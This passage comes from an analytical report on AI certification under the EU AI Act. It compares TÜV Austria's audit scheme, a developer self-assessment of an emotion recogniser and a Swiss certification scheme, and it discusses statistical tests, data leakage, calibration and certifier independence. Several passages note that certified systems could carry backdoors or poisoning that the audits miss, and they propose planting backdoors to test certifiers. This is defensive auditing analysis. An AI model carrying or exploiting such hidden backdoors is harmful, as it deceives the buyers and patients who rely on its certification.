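Levy and Perl want authorities to set numerical limits on failure. They cite the legal scholar Ebers, who objects that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny, and Wachter, who criticizes industry lobbying for producing broad exemptions in Article 6. On this view, a CE mark may show that a company completed the procedure but is little evidence of how well its system works.

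Defenders of the Act's approach can reply that no fixed number suits every use. Only 12 per cent of the Epic sepsis alerts at Michigan were correct. That may be tolerable in a hospital, where a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time. At the same rate, 440 of the 500 people whom the benefits tool flagged each month would have done nothing wrong, and some might lose their income during the investigation. A law can state the goal, and experts can write detailed standards for each use and revise them as attacks improve. Requiring outside checks for every system could also overwhelm the notified bodies, whose capacity the Commission must consider before it extends their role.

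Authorities could set a different limit for each use, as Levy and Perl propose. This would avoid a single threshold in the Act, which the defenders rightly consider a mistake. After two missed deadlines, it is also hard to rely on the promise that standards will supply the detail. Even a good standard would leave most Annex III providers to judge their own test results, and an honest provider can overestimate its own product, as Epic did with its sepsis model.

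The critics lack direct evidence, though, because no provider has yet had to meet Article 15. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to benefits tools and other Annex III systems without proposing a new law, but it must take into account how well internal control has prevented harm. Authorities could start collecting that evidence in December 2027 by retesting a random sample of self-assessed systems. If they tested 60 and all achieved their declared accuracy, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 20 self-assessed systems fall short of theirs.

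## Voluntary certificates for AI products

Most companies that sell decision support don't need an outside check under the AI Act, but they can pay for one. No law fixes what a voluntary certificate has to cover, so the buyer has to find out what it covers. TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, offers one of the more demanding schemes for individual AI systems. It has been developing the scheme since 2019 with machine-learning researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz.

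Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) describe the second edition of the scheme's audit catalogue in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*. Several of them work for TÜV Austria or its partners, so they are describing their own product. The catalogue covers software security, ethics and data privacy, but its core is a statistical test. The company defines where the system will be used, sets a minimum performance level based on the risk, and shows on independently sampled data that the system exceeds it.

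### A domain with a sampling plan

TÜV Austria asks for more than a list of operating conditions. The company must also describe how to draw test cases from the domain, because the same accuracy figure can mean different things under different sampling plans. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a camera system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80 per cent are blue and 20 per cent red:

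| Sample | Correct on blue parts | Correct on red parts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parts from production | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Equal numbers of each colour | 100% | 60% | 80% |

A brochure could advertise 80 per cent accuracy for either system, but the first is useless for red parts. Similarly, a system used on a hospital ward could be useless for patients who take beta blockers.

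The company has to set the minimum performance early in development, based on its business needs, the law and a risk analysis. This stops it from measuring the finished system first and choosing a limit just below the result. However, Schweighofer and colleagues base the tolerated chance of wrongly passing a system on the risk its developers are "willing to bear". Patients bear most of the risk from a ward alert, so the developers' willingness is a poor guide. Levy and Perl's proposal to have a public authority set the limit is better in this respect.

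The test has to show that the system's true accuracy exceeds the minimum, allowing for luck in the sample. Suppose the minimum is 90 per cent and the system gets 94 of 100 cases right. It doesn't pass, because a system with a true accuracy of only 90 per cent would do at least that well about 12 per cent of the time, and the usual limit is 5 per cent. If it gets 188 of 200 right, also 94 per cent, that chance falls to about 3 per cent and the system passes.

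### What the auditors found

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from their audits, though without saying how many systems they examined or how common each mistake was. Some of the mistakes would make a poor system look good:

| Mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Data only from Germany, Austria and Switzerland for a product sold across Europe | The result says little about other countries |
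| Filters that imitate difficult conditions in place of real images | Nobody knows how the system copes with the real conditions |
| Images from one video in both the training and test data | The model can recognise a scene it has already seen |
| Choosing or rescaling the inputs before separating the test data | The test data influence the model they are supposed to test |
| A test set that is too small | A good result may be luck |

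The third and fourth mistakes are examples of data leakage, in which a model gains information during development that it won't have in real use. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2017, in which researchers used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients to train a model to detect pneumonia. They first divided the X-rays at random, so images of the same patient ended up in both the training and validation data. The model could then score well by memorizing features of individual patients. When the researchers kept each patient's X-rays together, its performance fell.

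An auditor can detect this mistake from the data and the code that divided them, but not from the final accuracy alone. A certifier could also run the test on X-rays it collected itself from new patients, and the inflated score would disappear even if nobody found the leak.

### Robustness problems that remain open

For unusual inputs, the company must describe the abnormal situations it expects, collect test data for each, and show that the system recognises them and falls back to a safe procedure. For attacks, it must choose a way to measure how much an input has changed, consider possible defences, and run current attack methods that suit the model. If it adds a defence, it must measure how much the defence helps.

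This is much better than a test with random noise. But the description does not explicitly require adaptive attacks, which have broken many published defences. Schweighofer and colleagues also leave data poisoning, privacy attacks and the misuse of language models to future work. A certified system could therefore contain a backdoor that the robustness tests were not designed to find.

Distribution shift is another open problem. Measuring a system's accuracy in use can be expensive because somebody has to establish the right answers, so Schweighofer and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the inputs. They cite a theorem that limits the damage:

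|error before − error after| ≤ *d*

Here *d* is the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. If the share of red parts rises from 20 to 40 per cent and nothing else changes, *d* is 0.2, so accuracy can fall by at most 20 percentage points. The system that handles only blue parts would reach this limit, with its accuracy falling from 80 to 60 per cent.

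The theorem assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same. If the factory's customer starts to reject hairline scratches that it used to accept, the photographs will not change, but the system's accuracy may fall sharply. Monitoring the inputs would not detect this. It is also hard to estimate *d* reliably for complex inputs such as images.

In September 2026 TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV Austria and its research partners, advertised a scheme also called TRUSTED AI. Its press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), says companies don't have to wait for the European standards. It mentions numerous projects but doesn't say how many certificates were issued or refused, or whether the scheme now covers poisoning or customers' changes to a model.

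### An emotion recogniser certified by its developers

A company can also assess its own system with a published catalogue. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) did this in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, using a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is essentially a detailed questionnaire about fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

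Autischer and colleagues' system analyses faces for an art installation, where a film changes with the viewer's apparent emotion. It chooses between anger, fear, calm and surprise. The first version was right on 54 per cent of validation images, and its data lacked information on people's age, gender and race. The researchers enlarged the network, added photographs and used software to label these characteristics. The new version reached 68.19 per cent on the test data, above a minimum of 60 per cent, and they concluded that it met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

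They don't explain who set the 60 per cent minimum or why. Random guessing among four equally common emotions would be right 25 per cent of the time. The minimum may be reasonable for an art installation, where a mistake only sends the film in a different direction. But a buyer who wanted to monitor drivers for signs of fear would need a minimum based on the consequences of errors. The system is wrong for about 318 of every 1,000 test images.

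The average also conceals weak results:

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 68% |
| Women | 70% |
| Men | 66% |
| African-American people | 62% |
| Blurred images | 55% |
| People aged 70 or over | 46% |

The last two results are below the 60 per cent minimum. Autischer and colleagues accept the result for older people because they found no further training data and older people are not the installation's main audience. They also note that the exhibitors can prevent blurred images. These arguments are sensible for this installation, but the certificate should list older people and blurred images as limits on the operational domain. Otherwise a care home might buy a certified system that is wrong about most of its residents.

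The self-assessment was still worthwhile because it led to a more accurate system and exposed gaps in the data. The developers also published their code so that others can check it. However, they assessed only two of the catalogue's six dimensions. Other dimensions also carried a medium risk, but the developers had no time to examine them. A buyer therefore cannot judge the system's security against attacks from the pass.

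### Why higher confidence proves little

Autischer and colleagues also count higher confidence in the model's output as an improvement. The model converts its scores for the four emotions into percentages that add up to 100, and the highest percentage is its confidence. This rose from about 27 per cent in the first version to 78.7 per cent in the second.

A confidence figure is useful if it is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the model is right. Of 1,000 answers given with 80 per cent confidence, about 800 should be correct. The first version was right twice as often as its confidence suggested. The second is right 68 per cent of the time, so if 78.7 per cent is its average confidence over all test images, it is overconfident by about ten percentage points. The mismatch is smaller than before but more dangerous for decision support, because if software passes doubtful cases to a person,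 an overconfident model will pass on too few.

Confidence is also easy to raise without improving a single answer. Suppose the model's scores are 0.1 for anger and 0 for the other three emotions. The usual formula gives anger

e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + 3) ≈ 0.27

or 27 per cent. If a programmer multiplies all the scores by 24, the score for anger becomes 2.4 and its percentage rises to 79. Anger still comes first, so the answer is the same.

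Something similar may explain part of the reported increase. The first version was trained to produce the right pattern of scores, regardless of their size, while the second was trained to give the correct emotion a high percentage. The developers report no test of calibration, which would require sorting the answers by confidence and checking what share of each group is right.

### The Swiss scheme and ISO/IEC 42001

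*AI Assessment in Practice* describes a scheme that Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed with CertX, a Swiss certification company. They analysed 38 standards, laws and guidance documents and turned them into 139 objectives, each with one or more ways to show compliance. The company seeking certification makes the first risk assessment, and the certifier checks it.

The technical side is strong. Forster and colleagues reviewed 95 methods for assessing models and separate reliability tests into normal inputs, heavily disturbed inputs and inputs outside the operational domain. A system might do well on normal inputs and badly on heavily disturbed ones, and an average would hide the difference. But the applicant defines the expected performance and justifies the choice of measures. As with the TÜV Austria scheme, a certificate is informative only if it states the expected performance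 and the measures used.

The scheme has 62 objectives for human oversight, more than for any other topic. They cover, for example, whether people can monitor the system, control it and trace its decisions. These features are useful, but they don't show how often a doctor follows wrong advice. Forster and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight lacks established methods and measures. The experiments with planted errors in medical advice could supply such a measure.

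The team tried its tools on a skin lesion classifier and a system that detects vehicles on construction sites. They conclude that these trials show the scheme is effective, but they report neither a certification decision nor a fault that the scheme caught. The scheme did not yet cover fairness or data privacy, and the team expected language models to need new requirements.

A buyer is likely to come across a different kind of certificate, for ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. Autischer and colleagues point out that it is not a technical specification for individual AI systems. Like the ISO certificates for quality and information security, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore doesn't show how many patients a ward alert misses.

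The certificate still has some value because a product test covers only one version at one time, and good management makes it more likely that someone will notice when the next version is worse. Schweighofer and colleagues consider such a management framework necessary alongside their own tests.

### Forty-four requirements for a robustness audit

Owotogbe and colleagues provide a checklist for comparing these schemes. They screened 2,890 publications, kept 74 and derived 43 requirements for robustness audits. They asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and 81 per cent of the ratings were in agreement. Two respondents pointed out that the list neglected models, data and services from outside suppliers, so the researchers added a forty-fourth requirement to cover them.

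The survey is weaker evidence than it appears from these numbers. Only 8 per cent of the people invited responded. Of the 128 whose answers counted, 57 per cent were under 25, and 40 per cent had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. It is also easy to agree that an audit should check its data or document its findings. Deloitte, a large auditing and consulting firm, helped fund the research but had no role in its design or analysis. Most importantly, nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit, so it is unknown whether they help auditors find more faults.

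As a checklist they are still useful, because each requirement asks for something a buyer can look for:

| Requirement | TÜV Austria | Emotion recogniser | Swiss scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what the audit covers and leaves out | Written domain with a sampling plan | Two of six dimensions | Domain with normal, disturbed and outside cases |
| Use an independent assessor | Yes, if TÜV Austria does the audit | No, the developers assessed it | Yes, the certifier |
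| Test relevant attacks | Altered inputs, but not yet poisoning | None reported | Methods for altered inputs |
| Reassess after changes | Repeat the tests, with a stricter limit | No procedure described | Automatic tests after each change |

None of the three would yet help the buyer of a medical chatbot much with the requirement on suppliers. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, Owotogbe and colleagues want the audit to identify that dependency, assess what would happen if the model failed or changed, and state how limited access weakens the conclusion. A certifier could immediately add a sentence to the certificate about the effect of limited access.

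### Who checks the certifiers

In many industries, certifiers must be accredited, which means that a separate body has checked their competence and impartiality. Schweighofer and colleagues state that their approach is not part of an accredited scheme. They report that the accredited schemes available in September 2025 focused on management practices or single aspects of performance. A buyer could therefore choose between an accredited certificate that gave little information about the product and an unaccredited one that gave much more.

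The client usually chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. Owotogbe and colleagues want every audit to disclose who selected and paid the auditor and whether the auditor previously helped to develop or operate the system. Such disclosure would matter for the Austrian scheme. According to APA-OTS, it offers clients a first assessment, a gap analysis showing what they need to improve, and certification by TÜV Austria. If TRUSTIFAI advises a client on how to pass and TÜV Austria, its part-owner, then refuses certification, the refusal would reflect badly on TRUSTIFAI's advice.

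Certifiers can reply that their reputation is worth more than one fee, and that someone who already knows a system will find problems faster. The argument about reputation depends on buyers finding out when a certified product fails. Certifiers could make it more convincing by publishing how many applicants they refuse. Using different firms to advise and certify, and charging the same fee whatever the result, would also help. In the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, however, independent review was among the less popular requirements, with 76 per cent agreement and 20 per cent neutral.

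An independent certifier is of little use if it sees only paperwork. Autischer and colleagues first assessed the original emotion recogniser from its documentation, and discovered the low confidence and the imbalances in the training data only when they rebuilt and tested it. Owotogbe and colleagues would require the audit to state what the auditors could not inspect and how this limits their conclusion.

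A certifier's competence is harder for a buyer to judge. A robustness audit may need experts in machine learning, security, statistics and the field where people will use the product. Owotogbe and colleagues propose giving several auditors the same system and comparing their findings. An accreditation body could go further and plant faults in the system, such as a backdoor or a patient whose records appear in both the training and test data. A certifier that misses most of these faults should not issue robustness certificates.

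### When an update ends the certificate

Schweighofer and colleagues state that a certified model will generally lose its certificate if it is changed, because the statistical result applies only to the version tested. A company can have the new version tested again, but repeated attempts make it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. Suppose each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing a version that isn't good enough. If a company submits 20 such versions and the results are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

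They suggest dividing the 5 per cent among the versions in advance. For example, the first version might receive half and the next two a quarter each. The certifier then tests the first version at a limit of 2.5 per cent. If it passes, the certifier adds its share to the second version's, making the second limit 3.75 per cent. If it fails, that share is lost, and the second version's limit is a stricter 1.25 per cent. Over the whole series, the chance of wrongly passing any version stays at or below 5 per cent.

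This works well for a product with a few updates a year. If a company releases 52 versions a year and divides the 5 per cent equally among them, it would have to use a limit of about 0.1 per cent to test any version that follows a failure, which takes a much larger sample. The certifier would also need a rule for which changes count. Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that the effort put into reassessment should depend on how much a change could affect the robustness claim, and one practitioner in their survey warned against reassessing a system after every minor change.

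Automation makes frequent testing cheaper. The software that Forster and colleagues built starts a new evaluation whenever someone changes the model's code or data. The certifier should still keep its own test cases hidden from the developers and replace them regularly.
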